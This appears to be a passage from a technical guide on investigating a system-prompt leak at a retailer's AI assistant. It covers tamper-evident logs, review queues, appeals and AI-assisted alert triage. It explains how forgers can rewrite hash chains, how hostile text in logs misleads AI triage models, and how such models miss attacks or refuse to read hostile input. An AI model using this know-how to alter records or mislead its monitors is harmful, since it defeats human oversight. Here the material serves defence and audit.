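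The full input helps the retailer find the cause of the leak. The customer asked an ordinary question, and if the saved help passage contains no hostile instructions, the most likely explanation is that the model quoted its rules to justify a refusal. The retailer can then revise how the prompt tells the assistant to explain refusals, and has no reason to suspend the customer.

Masking the key changes the saved output, so it no longer matches what the model wrote. The application can store a fingerprint of the original output before masking it. An authorised investigator can later put the old key back into the text and check that its fingerprint matches the stored one. This check reveals accidental damage, but someone who can edit both the text and the stored fingerprint could still alter the record unnoticed. Hash chains and write-once storage address that problem.

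## Making the record tamper-evident

The saved record of session 88213 shows that 104 tokens reached the customer, including the refund limit. Several parties could have a reason to alter that figure or related records. An intruder on the retailer's servers may want to delete whatever shows how they got in. The engineer who left the API key in the prompt may want to change the version history, and probably has the access to do so. The retailer itself has a motive if the customer complains to a regulator or sues, because a log showing "0 tokens delivered" would make the disclosure look like a near miss.

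In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted complete chat conversations as evidence of product defects (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026, *VCT*). Proving that such a conversation is genuine still depends on ordinary methods, such as seizing a device or assuming that nobody altered the platform's logs. Customers can also easily forge a screenshot. An honest retailer therefore benefits from a record that it could not have altered unnoticed.

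Write-once storage prevents changes and deletions until a set date. A tamper-evident log allows them but lets anyone who checks detect them. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey explained that cryptography can reveal that someone deleted an entry, but preserving the entry requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They cite Cliff Stoll, who had attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

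### Write-once storage

Most operators will rent write-once storage from a cloud company. Amazon's S3 storage service offers a feature called Object Lock, and AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* sets out the kinds of lock and who can lift them:

| Lock | How long it lasts | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Until a set date | Users with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | Until a set date | Nobody, including the account's root user; the only way round it is to delete the whole AWS account |
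| Legal hold | Until someone removes it | Any user with permission to place and remove legal holds |
| Event hold | While the hold is on, and for a set period after its release | Releasing the hold only starts the final period; who can shorten that depends on the mode |

Governance mode mainly prevents accidents. AWS's web console sends the override by default, so an administrator with the bypass permission can delete a locked record there as easily as any other file. Compliance mode would stop both that administrator and the retailer's management from deleting the record. It would also stop the retailer from correcting a mistake, such as a retention date ten years too late, or erasing a customer's data when the law requires it. AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

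An event hold suits an incident because nobody knows at the start how long the case will last. The retailer could set a retention period of 90 days that starts when staff release the hold at the close of the case. If they release it on 20 December 2026, the record stays locked until 20 March 2027. If they forget to release it, the record stays locked indefinitely.

A lock protects only one version of a file. Anyone with write permission can still upload a new version under the same name, and an ordinary delete request still succeeds by adding a "delete marker". The locked version survives in both cases, but an investigator who opens the file by name will find the newer text or nothing. The retailer should therefore record the version identifier of each saved context in its case file.

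This kind of storage offers little protection against someone who controls the application, because they can write a false record and lock it. It also gives outsiders limited assurance, since a customer's lawyer would have to trust AWS, the retailer's account settings and the retailer's word that it uploaded the right file.

### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes changes visible on any kind of storage. The application calculates a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

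*h*(*i*) = *H*(record(*i*), *h*(*i* − 1))

*H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Three records from session 88213 might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| *i* | Record | Stored *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32:07, request sent with prompt version 47 | 5c1d |
| 2 | 14:32:10, stream stopped, 104 tokens delivered | 9e07 |
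| 3 | 14:32:12, session closed | 27b4 |

Someone now changes "104 tokens" to "0 tokens" in record 2. A verifier starts at the top, recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one. The outcome depends on how thorough the forger was:

| What the forger changed | Recalculated hashes | Where verification fails |
|---|---|---|
| The text of record 2 | 5c1d, d3f8 | Record 2, where the stored hash is 9e07 |
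| The text and *h*(2) | 5c1d, d3f8, 61aa | Record 3, where the stored hash is 27b4 |
| The text, *h*(2) and *h*(3) | 5c1d, d3f8, 61aa | Nowhere |

A forger who can write to the whole log therefore only has to recalculate every hash after the edit. An ordinary computer can do this for a day's 200,000 records in seconds.

The end of the chain is weak even against a less thorough forger, because no later record depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. Their hash chain detected the changes at every position except the last event. Cutting off the final hundred records would also leave a shorter chain that still verifies.

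Hash chains can raise false alarms too. The verifier has to hash exactly the same bytes as the application did, but two programs may write the same record with its fields in a different order or its numbers in a different format. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that allows only one way to write each record.

### Anchors and disappearing keys

Each hash depends on every earlier record, so a copy of one hash can reveal a change to any record up to that point. Sending that copy to an outside party is called anchoring. If the retailer sends the hash 27b4 at 14:33, a forger can still rebuild the chain, but the new chain ends in 61aa, which doesn't match the outside party's copy. The outside party needs only the 32-byte hash and learns nothing about the customer.

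Anchoring does not protect a record until the next anchor. A retailer that anchors once a day at midnight could rewrite the afternoon's records that evening, while one that anchors every hour has at most an hour to alter a record.

Schneier and Kelsey protect old records in a different way, with keys that the logging computer destroys as it goes. Before the log starts, the computer shares a secret key, *A*(1), with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each record it then does the following:

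1. It hashes the record into the chain and uses the current key, *A*(*j*), to calculate an authentication code, a fingerprint that nobody can produce without the key.
2. It derives the next key by hashing the current one: *A*(*j* + 1) = *H*(*A*(*j*)).
3. It erases *A*(*j*) for good.

An intruder who breaks in after record 3 finds only *A*(4). Hashing it gives *A*(5) and every later key, but nobody can run a hash function backwards to get *A*(2). The intruder therefore can't produce a valid code for a changed record 2. The trusted machine still has *A*(1), so it can derive every key and check every code.

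The scheme also guards against an intruder cutting off the end of a log. The trusted machine acknowledges the start of each log, and the logging computer writes a closing record before erasing the last key. An intruder who shortens a closed log cannot write a valid closing record at the new end. Each record has its own encryption key, derived from *A*(*j*), so the trusted machine can let a reviewer read one record without giving them the means to change it.

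Anyone who holds *A*(1) can forge the entire record. The disappearing keys therefore protect it against an intruder, and against an administrator if a separate team runs the trusted machine. If the retailer runs both machines, the keys prove little in a lawsuit against the retailer, which would need an anchor outside the company.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that two computers periodically exchange their latest hashes and each record the other's in its own log. This adds almost no overhead. If the retailer's assistant runs on ten servers that do this, someone who wants to rewrite one server's history unnoticed has to rewrite the others' as well.

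### Merkle trees

To check one record against a chain, an auditor who holds only the day's final hash needs every record after that one, about 100,000 on average, most of them about other customers.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The application hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For eight records with hashes *h*1 to *h*8, the calculation is:

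root = *H*( *H*( *H*(*h*1, *h*2), *H*(*h*3, *h*4) ), *H*( *H*(*h*5, *h*6), *H*(*h*7, *h*8) ) )

To show that record 3 is in the log, the retailer supplies the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: *h*4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash equals the root the retailer anchored, the record was in the log in exactly this form when the retailer calculated the root.

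Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Seventeen levels of pairs can hold 131,072 records and 18 can hold 262,144, so the proof for one of the retailer's 200,000 records takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the expected 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) also reports 14 hashes at that size, but its proofs averaged 1,006 bytes once the program had written them out. In the same format, the retailer's proof would be about 1.3 kilobytes, which is small enough to email.

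The saving grows with the size of the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach proved that any one event was in a log of 80 million with a proof of about 3,100 bytes. A hash chain would have required an average of 40 million hashes.

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log, and the retailer produces a new root every time it adds records. A consistency proof shows that a later version contains every record from an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. In the simplest case, the log grows from four records at noon to eight in the evening. The retailer supplies the combined hash of records 5 to 8, and the auditor combines it with the noon root. If the result matches the evening root, the first four records are the same as before. Other sizes take a few more hashes. With Crosby and Wallach's method, the proof for a log of 200,000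 records contains at most 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes.

Without such proofs, the retailer could show its regulator a log that records "104 tokens" and the customer's lawyer one that records "0 tokens". Each log would be valid on its own, and only comparing their roots would reveal that they differ. Crosby and Wallach conclude that a log is not tamper-evident unless somebody audits it. Their method requires everyone who submits an event to pass the resulting root to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

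When the retailer closes a session, it already emails the customer a notice with a reference number. It could add the log's current root, a string of 64 characters, to that notice. Few customers would ever look at the root, but the retailer could not know which of them had kept the email, so it would risk being caught if it later rewrote the log.

Certificate Transparency, a public system that logs the certificates websites use to prove their identity, uses the same kind of tree. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the current standard, says that the logs let an affected website find out about a false certificate but cannot prevent anyone from issuing one. The standard also says that the mechanism could log any kind of data. Because support conversations are private, a retailer would publish only the roots.

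Crosby and Wallach also found a way to prove that a list of search results is complete. Each record can carry a mark, such as "level 4", and every branch of the tree that contains a marked record carries the mark too. An auditor who asks for all level 4 incidents receives those records plus the hashes of the unmarked branches. Because the hashes cover the marks, the auditor can check that no marked branch is missing. The retailer could still keep an incident out of the results by grading it too low.

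### Three designs for AI systems

Ojewale and colleagues built the simplest of three designs that appeared in 2026. Their open-source Python library writes each event as one line in a file and links the lines with SHA-256 hashes. Approvals and other human decisions go into the same chain as technical events, so changing the record of who approved a prompt breaks the chain, just as changing an answer does. A verification function replays the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

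A hash chain alone cannot confirm that a log is intact, because a forger who can write to the file can recalculate the chain or remove its end. Ojewale and colleagues overstate its protection when they write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the log. They recommend signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, but the library's log has neither. They report no measurements of the overhead, though one SHA-256 calculation per event requires negligible computation compared with a call to a language model.

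#### Conversations that branch

A chain is designed for events that follow one another, but many chat applications let users edit an earlier question, ask for a new answer or delete a conversation. A customer might receive the refund limit in one answer, rephrase her question and get a harmless answer in its place. If the application keeps only the current version of the conversation, the record of the disclosure is lost even though no one tampered with it.

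Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT), by Xing and colleagues, keeps both versions when a user edits a question. The edit starts a new branch at that point, and the old one remains. VCT hashes each question and its answer as one unit, together with the model's settings, details of any uploaded files, the time and the previous unit's hash. A Merkle tree combines the ends of all branches into a root for the conversation, and a second tree combines all of a user's conversations into a root for the account. The user's device and the server both sign the account root, so neither can later deny it.

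When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces its root with a new hash:

*H*("DEL_SESSION", old root, time of deletion)

A user can delete a conversation's text, but the tree still proves that the conversation existed and when it was deleted. Someone who kept a copy can also show that it matches the old root. The user's phone and laptop exchange their signed roots directly to catch a server that shows them different histories.

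Xing and colleagues report that each cryptographic operation in their prototype took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 kilobytes of text, about the size of the retailer's context, the extra data increased storage by roughly 190 bytes, or 0.9%.

VCT has two gaps when it comes to a leaked system prompt. Its unit has no field for the system prompt, so an operator would have to add the prompt's fingerprint to the model settings. It also records a question only after the server has returned a valid answer. If a filter blocks the answer and the server returns an error, VCT does not record the attempt, even though a series of blocked attempts may be the best evidence of probing.

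The double signature is its most useful feature in a dispute, because the customer's device confirms which answer arrived. However, every customer needs a secret key on their device, which is realistic for users of a provider's own chat app but not for someone who opens a shop's support window once a year. The retailer could adopt the branches and deletion markers without the customers' signatures and anchor the roots elsewhere.

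#### Anchoring to a public blockchain

Agent Flight Recorder is designed for AI agents that may take thousands of actions in one task. For each action, Bindschaedler and colleagues record what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. They also record which documents, code versions and other agents were involved. They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

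The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 of them. It then combines each tree's root, *M*(*t*), with the result for the previous batch:

*R*(*t*) = *H*(*M*(*t*), *R*(*t* − 1))

If someone removes an entire batch, the next value of *R* no longer matches. The recorder publishes each *R* on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers. The operator keeps each event's content, encrypted under a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of 1,000 receives three keys. A court that obtains the key for a whole batch can read every event in it.

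Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering, each at ten positions in the log:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The results in the middle column hold only if the forger leaves the stored tree alone. Someone with full control of the computer can stop the logger and rebuild the entire tree, as Zhang notes of a similar system, but cannot alter the anchor.

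Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. An event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Recording the event that closes a batch took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to sign a transaction, but it can do this in the background.

The price depends on the blockchain and the size of the batches. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, which fluctuate. At the cheaper network's assumed fees, the retailer would pay $4.60 a day to anchor 200,000 records in batches of 100, or one batch about every 43 seconds. Anchoring once an hour would cost about six cents a day.

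The retailer may not need a blockchain. Even Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They say that if both sides of a possible dispute can agree on a neutral party in advance, a timestamping authority (a service that signs a hash together with the time) or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is worthwhile when the two sides have no such agreement. Two of the three researchers work at an institute for cryptoeconomics, and the team didn't run the alternatives for comparison.

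A customer's lawyer would probably accept a signed timestamp from a well-known authority more readily than a transaction on a blockchain the court has never heard of. This holds even though customers have agreed to nothing in advance, which seems to favour a blockchain. The retailer could reasonably use an hourly timestamp and keep the flagged contexts in write-once storage under an account that the assistant's engineers can't administer.

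| | Ojewale and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One hash chain | A chain for each branch, with Merkle trees for conversations and accounts | One hash chain, with a Merkle tree for each batch |
| Protection against the log's owner | Recommended but not built | Signatures by the user and the server | Roots on a public blockchain |
| Measured cost | None given | Up to a few milliseconds per operation; 0.9% more storage | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event; $2.30 per 100,000 events |
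| Main gap after a prompt leak | The owner can recalculate the chain | No field for the system prompt, and no trace of questions without a valid answer | An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace |

All three can keep the customer's words outside the chain and put only a hash in it, which matters if someone later has to erase those words. But an anchor can't restore lost text. If a storage failure destroys the retailer's only copy, the root still proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover its contents.

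### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a record has not changed since a certain moment, but not that it was accurate when the application wrote it. If a fault makes the application record 104 delivered tokens when the browser received 120, the hash chain will preserve the wrong figure. In session 88213, that difference determines whether the customer obtained the whole key. A wrong clock can also make the record show events in the wrong order. Comparing the record with the web server's log reduces the risk that such errors go unnoticed.

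Deliberate falsehoods are harder to catch, because an intruder who controls the logging computer can write any new entry and it will verify. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a clever attacker could log an imaginary attack hours after the real, unrecorded one. If the log's first sign of a break-in is at 16:00, investigators therefore can't assume that the entries from 14:00 are true.

A proof also doesn't identify who typed the questions. The retailer's record contains an account identifier, but a partner, a child or a thief with the password could have used the account. VCT's signatures have the same limit, because anyone with both the secret on the customer's device and her password can sign as her. Xing and colleagues' design doesn't cover the recovery of stolen keys. A valid signature is a good reason to ask the customer what happened, but it isn't enough on its own to accuse her.

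Finally, Ojewale and colleagues stress that an audit trail shows the order of events, but people must judge what caused them. If an engineer changed the prompt at 14:00 and the leak happened at 14:32, the change may have caused it, but the retailer still has to test both versions of the prompt.

### Looking for missing records

An action that was never logged leaves no broken hash, which Bindschaedler and colleagues describe as a basic limit of audit software. Operators can still make such omissions much harder to hide.

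Sequence numbers are the simplest check. If each record's number is one higher than the last, a jump from 4,117 to 4,119 shows that 4,118 is missing. But if the logger assigns the numbers, a session that never reaches the logger gets no number and leaves no gap. The retailer should therefore have its application number each request before sending it to the model, and write that number into the log.

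If someone cuts off the end of the log, the remaining record numbers still run without a gap, so numbering can't expose the deletion. Yağız and colleagues solve this by anchoring the record count together with the root. If the timestamping authority holds a root for 150,000 records at 18:00 and the log now ends at 149,200, 800 records have disappeared.

A heartbeat is a record that the application writes at a fixed interval, even if nothing has happened. The retailer's assistant could write one every minute and include the number of sessions since the previous heartbeat, about 139 on average. If an intruder switches off logging for ten minutes, ten heartbeats will be missing. Heartbeats also let an investigator distinguish a quiet hour at night from a broken logger.

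When anchors follow a regular schedule, outsiders can see when one is late. An operator may delay an anchor to gain time to rewrite its log, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that someone outside watch for late ones. An outage at the timestamping service can also cause a delay. The retailer should log the reason for each late anchor and treat the records between it and the previous anchor as less certain.

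A dishonest insider who controls the application can leave one session out of the log, number the rest without a gap and keep the heartbeats regular. The best check is a count the insider doesn't control. The model provider counts requests for its bill, so if it charges for 600,000 requests in a period and the log contains 599,400, the retailer has 600 to explain. Failed requests and retries will account for some of them, and a single missing session could go unnoticed among those. Matching the provider's request identifiers against the log one by one would find it, if both sides still have them.

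## Flagging sessions for human review

A flag marks a session for a person to review. The record of session 88213, for example, shows that the customer received the text stating the refund limit, but a person still has to decide whether she was trying to get it, whether it was fair to close her session, and whether other customers received the same text.

The reviewer first confirms that hidden context reached the customer, then tries to tell an accident or idle curiosity from deliberate extraction. The reviewer also identifies and corrects sessions closed by mistake, because 10 of the 28 alerts that pass the retailer's second check each day are false. The reviewer then looks for related sessions, because one badly worded rule can leak to many people who have never heard of a system prompt.

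### The review queue

| What raised the flag | Who looks first | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Live key or another person's data (level 4) | Security lead | At once, at any hour |
| Access rule that only the prompt enforces (level 3) | Engineer on duty | One hour |
| Customer's complaint about a closed chat | Reviewer | Four working hours |
| Report of a leak from outside | Reviewer | Same working day |
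| Business rules or tool descriptions (level 2), or repeated attempts from one account | Reviewer | Next working day |
| Routine sample | Reviewer | One week |

Level 1 disclosures need only a log entry, but at 28 cases a day, the retailer has few enough for someone to read those too. Reading them also shows whether the software grades cases too low.

Cases at the same level also need to be ranked. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for its Azure AI service scores suspicious patterns by how often they occur, how severe they are and whether they seem intentional. The retailer could sort its queue the same way. If nobody opens a case by its deadline, the software should pass it to the next person on the rota.

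The queue should also merge related flags. If hostile text on one help page causes 300 sessions to be flagged in an afternoon, reading each for ten minutes would take 50 hours. If the queue groups those sessions by the passage they share, a reviewer can treat them as one case and read a handful in full.

A flag needs an expiry date because it makes the detectors check the account's later sessions more closely. The retailer could remove it immediately for a false alert, after 30 days for a harmless disclosure, and after six months for deliberate extraction. The period should start when a reviewer closes the case, so that a backlog can't cause a flag to expire before anyone reviews it.

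### Reviewing a case

The review of session 88213 might go as follows:

1. **Compare the output with the prompt version in force.** The fingerprint identifies version 47. The reviewer has to use that version even if an engineer has since released version 48, because a deleted line would look like something the model invented.
2. **Establish what the customer received.** The reviewer checks the delivered text against the web server's log and grades only what got through.
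3. **Read the earlier turns and the retrieved passages.** The customer asked about a damaged lamp and never mentioned instructions. Meghnagi and colleagues advise investigators to ask what a compromised session could have reached, as well as what the attacker did. This one could reach the refund tool, but the assistant only looked up the customer's own order.
4. **Search for the same pattern elsewhere.** The reviewer searches the other flagged sessions for the copied words, the same prompt version and the same account. Suppose that nine more turn up from the two days since version 47 went live, and that the assistant was refusing a refund in all of them. The fault is then almost certainly in the prompt.
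5. **Choose an outcome.**
6. **Record the reasons.** The entry names the prompt version, the lines that reached the customer, the material the reviewer opened and any remaining doubt. It goes into the tamper-evident log, and a later correction becomes a new entry.

Judging intent in step 3 is the least certain part. An accidental disclosure usually follows a question about something else. A curious customer asks about the instructions once or twice and moves on. Someone who keeps rephrasing the request after refusals, returns in new sessions and then asks for a refund just under the leaked limit is probably doing it on purpose. Intent affects what happens to the account but not the severity level, since a leaked access rule is equally useful to anyone who has it.

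### Outcomes and the evidence they need

| Outcome | Evidence needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| False alert | Nothing in the output comes from hidden context | Reopen the chat or apologise, and remove the flag |
| Harmless disclosure | Real text reached the customer, all of it at level 1 or 2, with no sign of further use | Log it and add it to the weekly total |
| Incident | Level 3 or 4 text reached the customer, or a live key appeared in the raw output | Open an incident and pass it to the people who will repair the cause |
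| Account action | Repeated, deliberate attempts, an attempt to use what leaked, and agreement from a second reader | Restrict the account's access to the assistant |

A case can have two of these outcomes, for example when an attacker obtains an access rule and uses it. Session 88213 is an incident without account action.

The reviewer should record whether the detector was correct separately from whether a disclosure took place. If a filter stops a tone rule copied from the system prompt before the customer sees it, no disclosure took place, but the detector was correct. Labelling the case a false alert would encourage the team to loosen a detector that works.

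### Second readers and appeals

A wrong suspension harms the customer more than any other mistake in the table, so two people should read the case. Even professionals can make many mistakes when they work alone. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports a Microsoft experiment in which 52 security analysts sorted emails without AI help. On average, they caught 79% of the malicious emails, but their precision was 0.42, meaning that more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless. The scoring encouraged this by giving four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. A retailer that praises its reviewers for catching attackers may encourage the same mistake.

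If each reader would wrongly suspend one innocent customer in ten, two readers with independent errors would both wrongly suspend only one in a hundred. Requiring both to agree also lets more attackers escape, because two readers who each recognise 80% of deliberate cases will both recognise only 64% of them. The retailer can accept that, because the lasting protection comes from repairing the prompt and the refund tool. The readers' errors won't be fully independent, since both follow the same guidelines, but the second reader should at least decide before seeing the first reader's conclusion.

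Reviewers' standards also differ. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, a study of alert triage in a large company's security centre, describe analysts' expertise as hard to put into words, varying from person to person and shifting as the business changes. The retailer can measure the differences by having two reviewers read the same cases and calculating Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

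kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both reviewers call 64% of cases real, they will agree on about 54% by chance. Agreement on 85% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.67. The cases they disagree on show where the guidelines need an example.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. One analyst argued that acting too late is a greater risk than wrongly locking an account, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. That may hold for employees, but a customer has no administrator and may shop elsewhere.

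Customers therefore need a way to appeal, and someone who did not take part in the original decision should hear the appeal. Microsoft usually gives Azure customers a chance to explain or fix the problem before it suspends them, except after severe or repeated abuse. *Abuse Monitoring*, the documentation for Microsoft's healthcare chatbot service, describes a simpler remedy in which staff can see the prompts that led to an automatic block and lift the block themselves.

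The share of appeals that succeed is worth tracking. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans and 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024. About 4% of the appeals (1,500) succeeded. By the first half of 2026 the share had risen to 11%, although banned users were only slightly more likely to appeal (3.5%, up from 3.3%). The figures don't show why more appeals succeeded. A similar rise at the retailer would be a good reason to check whether the detectors or the reviewers had become too strict.

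### How many cases people can read

At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 1,019 raw alerts would take 170 hours a day. If each reviewer can read attentively for six hours, the retailer would need 29 on duty every day, including weekends. The 28 alerts that pass the second check take 4 hours and 40 minutes, which one person can manage.

The raw queue would also be miserable to work on. A reviewer who read 36 cases in a shift would find about two real disclosures every three shifts, and it is hard to stay careful when nearly every case is a false alarm. Thurner and colleagues, citing earlier research, link floods of false alarms to burnout and overlooked threats. But they also cite interviews by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not see false alarms as a primary problem. In the filtered queue, 18 of 28 cases are real disclosures, so the reviewer has a reason to read each one carefully.

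### What AI triage saves

The judge model in the retailer's second check is already a form of AI triage. Bono's experiment is the best measure of how much such triage helps. It involved 167 analysts, some of whom saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations. If those analysts read only the emails that the agent judged malicious, they would find 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as analysts working alone. About 83% of the gain came from removing harmless emails from the queue. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the analysts came from outside the company and were randomly assigned to work with or without the agent's help.

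The gain depends on the AI not discarding real cases. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, including 225 that came from the attack. They gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, tools to search the surrounding records and compared five common ways of organising its work. All five dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

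Two of their findings apply directly to leaked prompts. When the model's searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as if an empty search proved that nothing had happened. Asking the model to review its own decision also made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on to a person. This system missed only 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, which implies that people received about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At the same rates, people would review about 18 real and 12 false alerts from the retailer's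 1,019, close to the 28 cases assumed so far. The rates may not hold for the retailer, because nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and detecting a paraphrased refund rule is a different problem.

Accuracy can also fall over time. Chen and colleagues refined an AI agent's written instructions until the agent caught every threat in past alerts from four scenarios. On later alerts, it still caught every threat in three scenarios but only 81% in the fourth. They therefore recommend regularly checking the alerts the agent has closed and writing new instructions as soon as a check finds a missed threat. People take over if no version of the instructions catches every threat in the recent examples.

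Many practitioners are cautious for similar reasons. Most of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed preferred AI that assists with triage to AI that decides. As they delegated more work to it, their main worry shifted from false alarms to missing attacks because they relied on it too much. One manager's AI tool kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because it had no information about the company's schedule. The retailer's model would make the same kind of mistake if it were not told that the assistant is supposed to quote the returns policy.

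### When a person sees the AI's verdict

Having a person check an AI's work helps less than one might expect. The agent in Bono's experiment judged all the chosen emails correctly, so the researchers planted errors. Analysts who saw a malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that people should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared. Another option is to hide the agent's verdict from reviewers, which keeps their check useful.

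Psychologists call this tendency to defer to a machine "automation bias", and its strength is disputed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the studies that found the bias used online workers with little reason to be careful. But Bono's subjects were professionals doing a familiar task, whose pay depended on accuracy, so the retailer should take the risk seriously. Reviewers should record their own conclusion before the software shows them the AI's.

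### Text that misleads the AI reader

The text in a session record can change a language model's judgement about whether to flag it, but can't make a word-matching program ignore a match. Even an innocent record contains many instructions, because it includes the system prompt. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that hostile text in security logs misled GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, in 26.6% of tests on average without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defences. Summaries were more vulnerable than fixed labels.

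Newer models may resist deliberate attacks better, but *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026), a survey of 119 publications and other records, still lists such resistance among the field's persistent gaps. The retailer can limit the damage by restricting what the AI reader can do. The model should choose from a few fixed labels and have no access to tools, and it should run in an isolated environment, as CoSAI suggests for AI tools that analyse evidence. The model may discard an uncertain alert, but only a person should close a case that began with a match on the canary or the key.

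The model may also refuse to read a hostile message because its safety training leads it to treat the message as a request. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend keeping an alternative model for such cases, for example an open-weight one that the operator runs in isolation. Whether or not the retailer keeps one, its software must refer any refusal to a person for review and never count it as "no leak found".

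### Sampling what nobody flagged

The retailer misses two disclosures each day. One is among nearly 199,000 unflagged sessions, and the second check discards the other along with about 990 false alerts.

Staff time is far better spent reading discarded alerts than random unflagged sessions. Reading 20 discarded alerts a day should turn up about seven real disclosures a year, compared with about one every 27 years from reading 20 random unflagged sessions a day. Reading the alerts adds 200 minutes a day, which brings the daily load to eight hours. The software should mix them into the ordinary queue without marking them, so that reviewers don't assume they are harmless.

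A random sample of unflagged sessions reveals only very large failures. If a sample of *n* sessions contains no disclosures, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Finding none in 3,000 sessions rules out only rates above one in 1,000, or 200 disclosures a day, which is ten times the retailer's assumed total. Such a sample could still catch a new prompt that leaks in one session in 100 in a form the detectors don't recognise, such as another language. The application would have to deliberately save the contexts of the sampled sessions. For smaller failures, sessions that scored just below the detector's threshold are more informative.

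### Graded access to the record

Most reviewers don't need to know who the customer is, and some cases need only a few lines of text. The retailer can therefore open the record in stages:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector scores, suspected level, prompt version and a masked excerpt around the alert | Any trained reviewer |
| 2 | The full context, with names, addresses and order numbers masked | A stated reason, which the software logs |
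| 3 | The customer's identity | Approval from a second person, for an account action, an appeal or a notice to the customer |

The excerpt is enough if the customer asked for the instructions and the model printed harmless ones. The reviewer needs stage 2 for session 88213 because the excerpt doesn't show why the model quoted its rules. The reviewer can search for other sessions from the same account without stage 3, since the record identifies the account by a keyed hash.

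Microsoft's Purview, a set of tools that companies use to monitor how their staff handle data, similarly has one role for viewing AI activity and another for reading AI conversations. Microsoft's *MC1304292* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that analysts would be able to read prompts and answers linked to a risk alert without seeing the user's name unless someone with permission reveals it. Hiding the name protects a customer only partly, because people type their names and addresses into chats, and masking software will miss some of them.

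Each extra step also slows the reviewer down. In 2026 Microsoft began letting Purview investigators preview content from an alert without first opening a case, as they previously had to. Extra steps may make reviews less accurate too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If opening the full context means filling in a long form, a tired reviewer may accept the software's grade and close the case.

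The retailer should therefore make stage 2 quick, letting reviewers enter a one-line reason and proceed without waiting for approval. It should check afterwards how they use it. Each month, someone outside the review team could read a sample of the logged reasons, looking for reviewers who open far more records than their colleagues or who never open any.

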